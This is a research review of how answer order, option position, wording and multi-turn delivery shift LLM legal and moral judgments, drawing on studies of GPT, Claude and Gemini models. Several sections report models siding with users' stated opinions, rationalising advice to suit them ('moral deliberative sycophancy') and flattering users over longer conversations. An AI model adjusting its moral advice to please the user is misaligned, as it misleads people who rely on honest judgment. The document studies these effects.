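| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Every order effect in the table is a recency effect. With two ratings, the order of evidence moved the average rating across the scale's midpoint of 5.5 for both people and GPT-4o. Order changed GPT-5.2's ratings much less, and its order effect with two ratings was smaller than the human effect with one.

These averages alone don't establish the 0.23 difference for GPT-5.2, which has a standard error of about 0.25. The error is that large mostly because the cases differ greatly in how guilty the defendant looks, and the random draw gave each condition a slightly different mix of cases. The researchers found a clear order effect in GPT-5.2 after adjusting for the case, but they pooled trials with one rating and trials with two, so GPT-5.2 may have little or no order effect when it judges only once.

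### How does an intermediate judgment change the final one?

Asking for an intermediate rating increased the order effect by 0.93 points in people, 0.57 in GPT-4o and 0.37 in GPT-5.2. Bessis and colleagues found no significant difference between these increases, though the wide spread of the human ratings makes a difference hard to detect.

People and models differed more clearly in the direction of the change. In people, an intermediate rating lowered the final guilt rating by 0.54 when the exonerating part came last and raised it by 0.39 when the incriminating part did. People who had already given one judgment therefore moved further toward whatever they read next, which Wojciechowski and colleagues call the Evaluation Bias. In GPT-4o, an intermediate rating raised the final one in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27, which Bessis and colleagues call a measurement bias. GPT-5.2 fell in between.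 Its final rating hardly changed when the exonerating part came last and rose by 0.33 when the incriminating part did.

The belief-adjustment model can explain the human pattern, because an intermediate rating makes people update in two steps, and updating in steps produces recency. Wojciechowski and colleagues prefer an explanation from quantum probability, which uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but not the physics. On this account, a person who has read the incriminating part is still somewhat uncertain, and answering "guilty" removes that uncertainty. The exonerating evidence then acts on a changed state of mind and can have a larger effect. An earlier paper had already derived the Evaluation Bias from this theory, so the theory was not invented to fit the legal data.

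The researchers also argue that the order effect and the Evaluation Bias have a common cause, because cases with more of one had more of the other (a correlation of 0.84 across the six cases). This is weak evidence because the two measures share some data, which tends to produce a correlation even without a common cause. The researchers measured the order effect using only trials with two ratings, and their measure of the Evaluation Bias equals half the difference between the order effect with two ratings and with one. When they measured the order effect across all trials, the correlation was weaker and no longer significant.

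Neither theory explains why GPT-4o's ratings rose in both orders. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on its earlier number, meaning that its later rating stays closer to that number than it otherwise would, but this would fit only the trials in which the incriminating part came first, because the earlier number was presumably high. When the exonerating part came first, the earlier number was presumably low and anchoring should have lowered the final rating, which instead rose by more than a point.

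The researchers propose replacing the intermediate rating with a neutral question, to test whether the effect requires a judgment of guilt or whether answering any question is enough. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gives some reason to expect that other questions matter too. In that study, GPT-4o and a Claude model estimated several probabilities about the same scenario, including how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. The models' estimates changed substantially depending on whether they were asked for those likelihoods before or after the other probabilities.

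It is unclear how much one intermediate judgment changes the order effect in people. It roughly doubled the effect in the Polish study, but Engel and colleagues found no change. In Qiao and Lagnado's first study, the group that judged after each set of evidence also gave one intermediate judgment, and order made no significant difference to its final ratings. The studies differ in their cases and in the form of the question, and none of them shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

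### Can a prompt remove the effect?

Bessis and colleagues tried three versions of the system prompt, the general instructions that a model reads before the user's message. One told the model to act as a legal expert and to be impartial, fair and accurate. Another told it to take its time and reason carefully. The third also told it to be ready to justify its rating with specific elements of the case. The table gives the differences in points from the results with the ordinary instructions, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

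| Instruction | Order effect, GPT-4o | Order effect, GPT-5.2 | Rise from an intermediate rating, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as a legal expert | −0.19 | +0.03 | +0.16* |
| Reason carefully | −0.32* | +0.07 | −0.06 |
| Be ready to justify the rating | −0.16 | +0.39* | +0.23* |

Only the instruction to reason carefully clearly helped, and only in GPT-4o, where it reduced an order effect of about 1.5 points by roughly a fifth. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled its order effect, which had averaged about 0.4. No prompt removed the order effect in either model, and none reliably changed how much an intermediate rating raised GPT-4o's final ratings.

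When instructed to reason carefully, GPT-5.2 also gave average ratings that looked more like the human ones. Giving an intermediate rating lowered the final rating when the exonerating evidence came last and raised it when the incriminating evidence came last. This change in pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

These are weak versions of the remedies, because the model could write only a number and so could not list the evidence on both sides before deciding. The researchers avoided asking for written reasoning because it might introduce its own intermediate judgments and confuse the comparison. Their results are therefore evidence against short instructions as a safeguard, but they don't show whether written reasoning would help.

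### How far do the results reach?

The 720 trials come from only 24 versions of the material, which combine six cases, two orders, and either one or two ratings. Each version ran about 30 times, so the results measure the models' response to these six cases precisely but provide little evidence about other cases. The typical order effect could well be smaller, because Wojciechowski and colleagues chose cases in which they thought order effects were plausible, and real court trials rarely divide neatly into an incriminating half and an exonerating half.

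The comparison with people is only approximate, despite the matching numbers, because the procedures differed. The human participants read the cases in Polish, while the models read an English translation by a member of the research team. Each person also judged all six cases, so earlier cases could have influenced later judgments, while the models started fresh with each case. The finding that a newer model had a smaller order effect than people is fairly secure because the difference is so large, but the procedure could account for small differences in the table.

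Bessis and colleagues reran the experiment at a lower temperature, and the average ratings correlated almost perfectly with the originals (0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2). They take this as evidence that the biases do not depend on temperature. But the ratings differ so much between cases that, for GPT-5.2, the correlation would be nearly as high even if the order effect had vanished. Comparing the size of the order effect at the two temperatures would have been a better test.

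Both models come from OpenAI, and not all other models favour late evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of scientific evidence at different positions among nine neutral passages. Claude Opus 5 gave the evidence more weight when it came later, while Qwen3, an open-weight model, gave it more weight when it came first. Position had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. The neutral passages did not conflict with the evidence, so the contrast effect in the belief-adjustment model cannot explain these differences. In the criminal cases, reversing the two parts changes both the position of the evidence and what the model has read before it, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes.

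The models also rated the probability that the defendant committed the crime, which is a judgment of fact. When someone asks for moral advice, the facts are often agreed and the hard part is weighing them, so the order effect may be larger or smaller.

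## How can a test tell a change of moral judgment from a bias toward an answer's position or wording?

Most tests of moral judgment have a model pick from a short list of answers, such as A or B, yes or no, or Case 1 or Case 2. When its pick changes, its moral judgment may have changed, or it may simply favour the first option, the label "A" or the word "no", whatever the case is about. This bias has to be ruled out before the effect of fact order can be measured.

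### Swapping the options

Suppose a model picks "A: report" over "B: do not report" in Nadia's case, and a tester then swaps the two options in a new conversation. If the model now picks B, it has recommended reporting both times, which suggests a preference for reporting. If it picks A again, it has given opposite advice on the same facts.

Single answers are noisy, so it is better to compare rates. Suppose the model recommends reporting in 80% of runs when that option comes first and in 40% when it comes second. If coming first raises the rate by as much as coming second lowers it, the average of 60% estimates the model's preference for reporting, and half the difference, 20 points, estimates the effect of position. The average alone can mislead, because a model that always picked the first option would average 50%, which looks like an evenly balanced judgment even if the facts had no influence.

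This swap can't separate the effect of an option's label from the effect of its position, because A always comes first and the two change together. To separate them, the tester needs a third layout that keeps the options in place and exchanges only their labels. The table shows the advice of three simple models.

| Layout | Picks by content | Always picks the first option | Always picks "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
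| A: report, B: do not report | Report | Report | Report |
| A: do not report, B: report | Report | Do not report | Do not report |
| B: report, A: do not report | Report | Report | Do not report |

Researchers have swapped the order of answer options in moral tests since at least 2023, when Scherrer, Shi and colleagues released MoralChoice, a set of scenarios with two possible actions each. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, they put the scenarios to 28 models in several question forms, with the actions in both orders, and averaged the results. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* that position and label biases distorted the consistency scores of twelve models.

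### Preferences that came from the layout

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave models up to 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. The models chose "Case 1" or "Case 2", and Takemoto inferred from their choices whom they preferred to save. Most of the models, like most people, seemed to favour humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

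*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, and then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)". Almost all the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no usable answer.

A model that always chooses "(B)" shouldn't appear to have preferences. Oh and Demberg traced such apparent preferences to the program that wrote the scenarios, which had not balanced the positions of the two options. About three quarters of the options that favoured the larger group were in Case 1, as were about three quarters of those that favoured pets over humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to prefer larger groups to smaller ones and pets to humans.

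Once the scenarios were balanced, GPT-4 and some other larger models still showed preferences, though many differed from the ones Takemoto had reported. Oh and Demberg also tried 16 versions of the prompt on four open-weight models. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, made the same choice in all 16 for only 12.6% of scenarios. Their conclusion that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas goes further than the evidence. Agreement across 16 versions is a demanding standard, and at the temperature they used, repeating a single prompt would presumably have changed some answers too. When one option killed people and the other spared them, the models answered accurately across versions, so layout seems to matter most when a model has no strong preference.

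Their data also show why the third layout is useful. Mistral 7B changed its choice in 10% of scenarios when only the labels were swapped, and in 78% when the contents were. These figures fit a preference for a place in the list. Oh and Demberg attribute them to a preference for a label, but a model that favored a label would have changed its choice in both tests. Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice in 37% of scenarios when the labels were swapped and 19% when the contents were. Opposing label and position biases would produce this pattern, because they partly cancel when the contents are swapped.

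### What is a model doing when it says "no" too often?

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reported a yes-no bias, in which models tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice. Suppose a roommate needs help while you are on an important call. Answering "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" is contradictory. The first experiment compared 285 people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the bias was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the four models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say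 No*. A version of Llama 3.1 without chat training did not show the bias, so chat training may be the source.

When a question ends with "answer yes or no", "no" is a particular word, comes last, and rejects what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separated these three properties using 20 dilemmas, 19 of them from Cheung and colleagues.

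The first step measures the model's stance without a yes-or-no question. The model rates an action, or its alternative, under 48 combinations of scale, direction and wording. The balanced average ranges from −1 to +1, where +1 means full endorsement of sacrificing someone for the greater good. Leading models gave stable ratings, with a typical spread between equivalent forms of 0.12 to 0.21. A small Qwen model had a spread of 0.40 when it answered without reasoning first.

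The next step is to ask both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", so that a consistent moral view requires "yes" to one and "no" to the other. If we add the two shares of "yes" answers and subtract 1, a consistent model scores zero. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the first question 50% of the time and to the second 20% of the time. Its score is 0.5 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.3, which indicates a bias toward "no".

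Then the tester reverses the order of the options, so the question ends "answer no or yes". Suppose the shares of "yes" rise to 60% and 30%, for a score of −0.1. The average of the two scores, −0.2, is the pull toward the word "no". Half the difference between them, −0.1, is the pull toward the last option, which was "no" in the first order and "yes" in the second. The two pulls add up to the original score of −0.3.

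In Huang's data, a Claude Sonnet model had a bias of −0.32, with −0.18 from the answer's position and −0.14 from its wording. The smaller Claude Haiku had a bias of −0.86, with −0.33 from position and −0.53 from wording. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models had biases close to zero.

A model biased toward "no" might favour the word itself, or it might tend to deny whatever a question proposes. The last step distinguishes these by replacing the words with arbitrary labels, say K for yes and M for no, and then swapping them. A model that tends to deny would favour whichever label means no. In the first version of the paper, from July 2026, Huang found essentially no such tendency in any leading model.

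The November revision, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers more models and finds an exception in GPT-5.6 Luna. Its raw bias was only −0.08, but the pull attached to the meaning of its answer was 0.42. With more reasoning, that pull fell to 0.22 while the raw bias barely changed. The raw bias is the sum of the separate pulls, so large ones can cancel out. Detecting this pull required arbitrary labels, because balancing the verbs and the printed order would not have revealed it.

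Huang accepts that the original shift toward "no" is real but argues that it usually comes from the answer format, not from a moral view. On Cheung and colleagues' exact wording, Claude Sonnet's bias was −0.12, and balancing the printed order of the answers changed it to +0.01. The uncertainty range for the balanced result is −0.12 to +0.16, so a modest bias could remain. Huang's main results come from newer models, so we don't know how much of the original shift of 9.8 to 33.7 points came from the answers' position.

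### Why a small bias can be misleading

Position and wording have more influence when a model is close to undecided. Huang describes this with a simple formula:

*P* = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*)

*P* is the probability of endorsing the action, and θ is the model's stance. The offset *m* is how far the answer format shifts the model's answer. It is added in one format and subtracted in the mirror image. A smaller *s* means a more decisive model. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5.

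If *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2, the two formats give 73% and 27% on a dilemma where the stance is zero, a gap of 46 points. On a dilemma where the stance is 0.8, they give 99% and 95%. The susceptibility is the same in both cases, but a tester who used only the second kind of dilemma would find almost no bias.

In Huang's data, GPT-5.4-mini, run without reasoning, had almost no bias even though it was near a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so it seems robust. Gemini 3 Flash also looked unbiased, but it was near a tie on only three dilemmas, and the fitted formula suggests two sizeable pulls in opposite directions.

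### Do other ways of asking matter too?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made trivial edits to 2,939 Reddit posts and retold them from another point of view. They also added persuasive lines, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". The persuasive lines flipped 10.8% of verdicts, but some of those flips may be reasonable, since other people's opinions are information.

They then kept the text the same and changed the instructions, using a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts. Some prompts asked for the verdict first, others asked for the explanation first, and a third kind put the instructions in the system prompt. Verdicts from any two of these prompt types agreed only 67.6% of the time. Agreement on ordinary posts is probably higher, because the sample represented four verdicts equally. The most stable verdict by far, which blamed the other party, made up more than half of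 the original verdicts but only a quarter of the sample. Even so, moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on the unedited posts, against a noise floor of 3.9%.

When the models received only the story and could reply freely, 55% of verdicts changed. The share blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and many replies gave no verdict. Some of that 55% is classification error, because two people who sorted such replies into the five verdicts agreed on 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator.

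A replication of a trolley study shows how a test can mislead even if its results hold when the options are swapped. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, meaning that it more often endorsed killing one person to save five. Their prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and asked "Should I pull the lever?" *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* varied that prompt, using o3-mini because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. These are the percentages of "yes" answers.

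| Model and case | Original | "No or Yes" | Full description | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Switch | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| o3-mini, Switch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, Push | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini, Push | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |

Reversing "yes or no" did not change GPT-4o's rate on Switch, but describing the case raised it from 14% to 100%. Most of its original replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, so the low rate did not reflect a moral objection to pulling the lever. The difference between the models disappears on Switch and partly remains on Push.

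The paper attributes the refusals to the advisory question "Should I?". That can't be the whole explanation, because the refusals also stopped when the full description replaced only the opening sentence and the question stayed the same. The permissibility question is also not quite equivalent to the original, since someone can coherently hold that an act is allowed without advising it. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, called pushing permissible in 92% of replies but recommended it in at most 7%.

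### Controls for a test of fact order

Suppose a tester lists Nadia's options in the same order as her reasons. A model that picks the last option 70% of the time, regardless of the facts about the dog, would recommend reporting in 70% of runs when the barking comes last and in 30% when it comes first. This would look like a 40-point recency effect in moral judgment, but it would come entirely from the order of the options. The tester should therefore use both option orders equally often with each order of the facts, and swap the option labels separately. Keeping one option order throughout would also remove the false effect, but a strong position bias could then push the rate of each answer so close to 0% or 100% that a real effect of fact order would disappear. For the same reason, the test needs cases where the model doesn't already give the same answer almost every time.

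Testers should repeat each prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance, and alternate between the ways of presenting the facts rather than testing them one after the other. In the trolley replication, GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers to an unchanged Switch prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days. A tester who ran one order of the facts before that drop and the other after it would have found a 16-point difference even if order had no effect.

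Repeating one wording is not enough, though. Huang found that answers to repeats of a single form were nearly unanimous, while the variance across equivalent forms was up to ten times as large. Searching for one unbiased prompt is unlikely to help either. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) reports that asking for a justification in a non-moral task reduced GPT-4's bias toward the first response but increased GPT-3's. It is better to ask the question in several forms, check that they ask for the same kind of judgment, and report each result as well as the average.

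Averaging can hide the effect of order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, reversing each pair of situations changed a model's ranking of seven moral principles, or whether it had a consistent ranking, in 26 of 30 sets. Swapping two principles in the ranking was enough to count, so not all of these changes were large. But after averaging over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking.

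Free-text answers remove the list of options. The model says what it would do, and another model or a person classifies the reply, ideally without knowing the order of the facts. Huang collected 23,035 such replies, and 97.5% clearly committed to one course of action. When two judge models both counted a reply as committed, they always agreed on which course it favoured. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that sorting replies into five kinds of blame is much less reliable, so a test should use few categories, with a separate one for refusals. Tennant and colleagues' multi-turn test avoids a list by ending with an open question. The wording of an open question can still bias the answer, so the tester should vary that too.

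## Do models give different moral advice when reasons arrive in another order or over several turns?

Tennant and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the University of London and the Technical University of Berlin ran the most direct test so far. They set out to measure moral robustness, which they define as a model's capacity to reason soundly about moral questions over time and across contexts. A robust model changes its advice when given new, morally relevant information and otherwise keeps it. They count the order of the reasons and the number of turns as irrelevant, though in some conversations a listener can learn something from the order.

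### From 200 dilemmas to 48,000 conversations

One study used 100 everyday dilemmas and 100 dilemmas that an AI agent might face, all of which reasonable people could disagree about. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, reduced each to a scenario, a "Should I do X?" question, one reason for doing X and one reason against.

The user then gives the two reasons in either order, in one message or over two turns, as in Nadia's case. In the two-turn version, the first message contains the scenario, the question and the first reason. Every conversation ends with the user asking, "So what do I do?"

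Each of these four deliveries came in 15 versions, which combined three options for the user's opinion with five for what the user added before the final question. The user gave no opinion, leaned toward the action, or leaned against it. The user added nothing, small talk about a pleasant topic such as the weather, or a relevant new fact, and the researchers repeated the small talk and the new fact in capital letters to convey emotion. The capitals made no difference. Each model therefore had 200 × 4 × 15 = 12,000 conversations. The four models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, all with their default reasoning switched on.

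The models answered in free text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each reply at one of nine points from −1 to 1. A plain "no, do not do it" is −0.75, an even "it depends" is 0, and advice to do only part of the action is 0.25. To check these scores, two people scored 50 replies per model. Gemini matched the human scores exactly 86% of the time, and the two people matched each other 94% of the time. Neighbouring points are easy to confuse. For instance, GPT-5.4 Pro told a charity organiser on a tight budget to buy only essential items from a shop that sells sweatshop goods, and that reply could reasonably score 0.25 or 0.5. Gemini and the human scorers probably agreed more than 86% of the time on whether a reply recommended the action at all.

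### One dilemma in two orders

In one of the everyday dilemmas, the user is on holiday at a resort, has discovered unethical practices by the management, and asks whether to expose them. The reason against exposing them is that the user could carry on enjoying the holiday, and the reason for is that the management exploits local people and destroys the environment.

The user first gave Claude the holiday as a reason against exposing the resort. Claude already leaned toward exposing it, called the holiday a weak excuse for silence, and asked how serious the practices were. When the user then described the exploitation, Claude replied that this was serious and that the user should act.

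In the reverse order, the user would describe the exploitation first and mention the holiday only after the model had replied. The facts are the same, but the last message now sounds like someone looking for a way out. A model that gives extra weight to the latest message would advise less firmly here than in the first conversation. Only a very strong order effect would reverse the verdict, though, because one reason is so much weightier than the other. The charity dilemma is closer to balanced, so a small order effect could change the verdict there.

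### What order and splitting did to the advice

Reversing the order of the two reasons flipped the verdict in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 22.3%. Presenting the reasons over two turns instead of in one message flipped 10% to 24% of verdicts.

The researchers also estimated average effects with a regression on the nine-point scores. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The two columns on order show how much the odds of a score more favourable to the action rise when the reason *for* comes last instead of the reason against. The final column shows how much they rise when the user says they favour the action instead of opposing it.

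| Model | Order, one message | Order, two turns | User's stated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.02 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.04 | 1.64 | 1.61 |

All four models show a recency effect over two turns, and none shows a statistically significant order effect within one message. An odds ratio of 1.64 is moderate. It moves the chance of a favourable score from about 44% to 56% when a model is otherwise equally likely to score a case favourably or unfavourably, and moves it less when one outcome is already clearly more likely.

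The effect of splitting the reasons over two turns is mostly an order effect. Splitting shifts the advice toward the last reason, and shifts it more when that reason is against the action. When the reason against came last, splitting made all four models less favourable to the action than they were when both reasons came in one message. When the reason for came last, splitting made Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro more favourable, while Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed.

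These pooled figures may understate the effect of order in an ordinary conversation, because two fifths of the conversations include a new fact strong enough to outweigh both original reasons. Tennant and colleagues also compared the models' judgments just before that fact arrived. For GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models, the odds ratio between the two-turn orders was between 2.9 and 3.8 on the AI-agent dilemmas and about 2 on the everyday dilemmas. For Claude it was about 1.5 on both sets and not statistically significant. The separate regressions are not strictly comparable, but order clearly mattered a good deal at that point for three of the four models.

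### Opinions, small talk and new facts

When users stated an opinion, the average scores of the Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved 0.04 to 0.13 points toward it. The scale is two points wide, so the largest average shift is the 6.5% the paper reports. In individual cases, the shift reached 1.5 points. Claude showed no significant shift in either direction.

That figure is an average shift, so it can't be compared directly with the flip rates of 13% to 22%, which count reversals. The odds ratios put both on one scale, and they show that the order of two reasons affected GPT-5.4 Pro's answers about as much as the user's stated opinion did. Claude's answers were affected by the order but not by the opinion.

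Comparing opposite opinions also isolates the effect of the user's opinion better than comparing an opinion with none. When the user was going to state a view, the researchers scripted the model's first reply ("Well, what do you think you should do?"). Conversations without a stated view lack both the opinion and that scripted reply.

Models have sided with the user more in other experiments. *ELEPHANT* (2025) gave models each side of a moral conflict separately, told by the person on that side, and they affirmed whichever side they were given in 48% of cases. In that experiment the whole story came from one party, whereas Tennant and colleagues added a single sentence to a neutral description. Reasoning may also have reduced the effect in Tennant and colleagues' experiment. Blandfort and colleagues, who used everyday dilemmas from the same collection, found that stating the user's preference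 influenced models less when they reasoned before choosing.

The models may also have adjusted their reasons to suit the user, which Tennant and colleagues call moral deliberative sycophancy. In the charity dilemma, a user told Gemini 3.1 Pro that they thought they should buy the goods. It finally advised buying them, partly because the user must "already feel that buying them is the most practical choice". A judge model found more of this rationalising language when the user had stated a view, but it also found some when the user had not, so part of it is how these models give advice anyway.

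Small talk had almost no effect, moving average scores by at most 0.03 points. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any effect under 0.2 points as negligible. That limit is generous, since the effect of the user's opinion would also count as negligible, but the effect of small talk is so far below it that the conclusion still holds.

Relevant new facts moved the advice much more than anything else, by up to 0.66 points on the everyday dilemmas. A remark about the weather changed nothing, even though it came after both reasons. The advice therefore depended on what the messages said and not only on which came last.

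Tennant and colleagues raise the possibility that the recency effect is a subtler form of siding with the user. Someone who hears advice and then brings up a consideration against it may seem to be hinting at the answer they want. Claude's results are evidence against this as a complete explanation, because Claude ignored openly stated opinions and still favoured the last reason. It would have to respond to hints while ignoring plain statements, which is possible but odd.

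### Was Claude steady or stubborn?

Claude's judgments changed least in response to new facts. On the everyday dilemmas, they shifted by up to 0.4 points in either direction. On the AI-agent dilemmas, a new fact in favour of acting shifted them by only 0.15 points on average, usually too little to change the verdict. Facts against acting still had an effect. The pattern was similar when the researchers introduced a new person with something at stake instead of a new practical constraint.

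A model that never updated its judgment would show no order effect, so some of Claude's steadiness could be a failure to respond to new information. The resort conversation suggests a more favourable reading. After Claude had advised exposing the management, the user added that there was no phone service, that armed guards searched every departing guest's devices, and that the boat left in two hours. The user then asked whether the only rational choice was to drop the idea. Claude still advised exposing the management but changed the plan, telling the user to stay safe, memorise the details and report them from home. This seems right, because the new facts were a good reason not to smuggle out evidence that afternoon but no reason to stay silent the following week.

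Claude also wrote that each round of the conversation had "escalated constraints to justify inaction". Tennant and colleagues wonder whether it suspected a test. There were some grounds for suspicion, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new facts under instructions to change the other model's mind, so each fact came with an argument. A large change in a model's judgment could mean that it took the information seriously or that it gave in to the pressure, and a small change is just as ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored the replies, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the Gemini models may look more responsive partly because Gemini is persuaded by its own style of argument.

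*FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, SYCON Bench, on similar grounds. SYCON Bench counts how often a model abandons its position under repeated disagreement, but the user never offers a valid reason. A model that resists only empty pressure and one that would also reject a good argument would therefore both score as "no flip". Tennant and colleagues improved on this by including relevant facts. However, they did not try to judge independently how much each fact ought to matter, which would be necessary before calling a small shift a fault.

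Consistency in one respect also doesn't guarantee consistency in others. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, training a model on moral argument more than halved how often it changed its answer when the answer options were reversed, but its acceptance of the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

### How many of the flips are noise?

Each conversation ran only once, so nobody knows how many of these verdicts would have flipped on an identical rerun. In reruns by van Nuenen and Sachdeva and in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, about 1% to 14% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. A flip rate of 13% could therefore be mostly noise, but a rate of 22% probably isn't.

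This experiment could also be noisier than those. Over two turns, a small difference in the model's first reply can grow into a larger one in its last. The judge's errors also add noise. If it misread the direction of 3% of replies at random, about 6% of pairs would appear to flip with no change in the advice.

Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas without an obvious answer, which raises their flip rates further. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models whose initial preferences were near 50:50 tended to flip more when the context changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that editing a story flipped roughly twice as many verdicts when a model's repeated answers to the dilemma varied widely as when they were nearly unanimous. Tennant and colleagues' rates are therefore weak evidence about questions where one answer is clearly better. The rates also count only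 reversals, so they include a small move from "do part of it" to "leave part of it undone" but omit a larger one from "do part of it" to "definitely do it".

The average recency effect is much better supported, since noise should not favour the later reason in all four models. The one-message conversations also serve as a control, because they used the same models and judge and showed no clear order effect.

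The reported significance is somewhat too strong. The regression allows advice to be more favourable on some dilemmas than others, but assumes that order affects every dilemma equally, so it treats the 15 versions of a dilemma as more independent than they are. Even if all 15 carried no more information than one, the two-turn order effects would shrink from 8–10 standard errors to 2–2.6. Because four models agree, that is still good evidence of a recency effect. I trust the direction of the effect, and treat 13% to 22% as an upper estimate of how often order itself reverses advice on dilemmas like these.

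### How far do two reasons and five turns generalise?

Real users rarely give exactly one reason on each side. With ten facts, the last one might matter less because it is a smaller part of the case, or the model might stick to an early answer whatever follows. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, since no conversation ran past five turns and every user message followed a template. The template also introduces the second reason abruptly, without a phrase like "I forgot to mention" or "but then again" to show why the user is raising it. Tennant and colleagues suggest using longer cases with more considerations, which would also show whether models switch back and forth.

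No direct replication on newer models has turned up. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* provides the closest check on the effect of a longer conversation. It compared the answers of 19 model configurations in one session with their answers in separate conversations. On a question about a patient's responsibility for their behaviour, the average answer was about 4.4 out of 5 in one session and 4.0 in separate conversations. When allocating treatment between two patients, the models chose at random 83% of the time in one session and 64% of the time in separate conversations. Random choice was the most common answer in both, but the 19-point difference is not trivial. The study presented the facts of each case all at once, so it is only indirect evidence about piecemeal disclosure.

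*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it measures undesirable conduct such as flattery, not moral verdicts. Models that behaved well in their opening reply mostly behaved well in longer conversations too. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, falling from sixth place on opening replies to fourteenth in longer conversations, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from fourth to fifth. Behaviour over several turns can therefore change between versions of a model, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 may not describe its successors. Newer versions aren't always steadier, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed at least as much recency over two turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

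## Do a model's own earlier replies change its later moral judgments?

Tennant and colleagues found that models favoured the second of two reasons when the reasons arrived in separate turns, but did not clearly do so when both came in one message. The model's own reply between the two turns may explain the difference, since the model reads it along with the second reason. But if the reply worked by committing the model to its first verdict, the first reason should have gained weight, and instead the second did.

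To measure the effect of a model's earlier replies, an experimenter has to keep the user's messages the same and change only the replies. Most studies of moral judgment over several turns also change other things.

### Reading a story or talking to its narrator

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared models that read about a conflict to models that discussed it. It used 100 posts from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. The top-voted verdict blamed the poster in 14 and cleared the poster in 86. Claude Opus 4.6 split each post into short segments, typically eight, and seven other models received these one per turn, in story order.

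In the passive version, the model reads the original segments, and the researchers insert "Noted." as its reply to each one. In the active version, a second copy of the model plays the poster and rewrites each segment as a casual message. The tested model writes its own replies and is instructed to ask questions, point out what the poster may be missing, and not just agree.

After each segment, the researchers add a question asking whether the person was in the wrong, with the options A and B. They record the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token, without letting it write an answer. They repeat this with the options swapped and average the two results to cancel position bias. They then delete the question from the conversation. This avoids the problem in the criminal cases, where asking for a rating halfway through changed the final one.

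People tend to begin such stories with background, such as who lives with whom, and 58% of the segments in the first third contain only background. Claude also labelled each segment by which way it would sway a judge who heard only that segment.

| Top-voted verdict | Part of the story | For the poster | Against the poster | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At fault | First third | 29% | 26% | 45% |
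| At fault | Middle | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| At fault | Last third | 31% | 54% | 14% |
| Not at fault | First third | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Not at fault | Middle | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| Not at fault | Last third | 55% | 30% | 16% |

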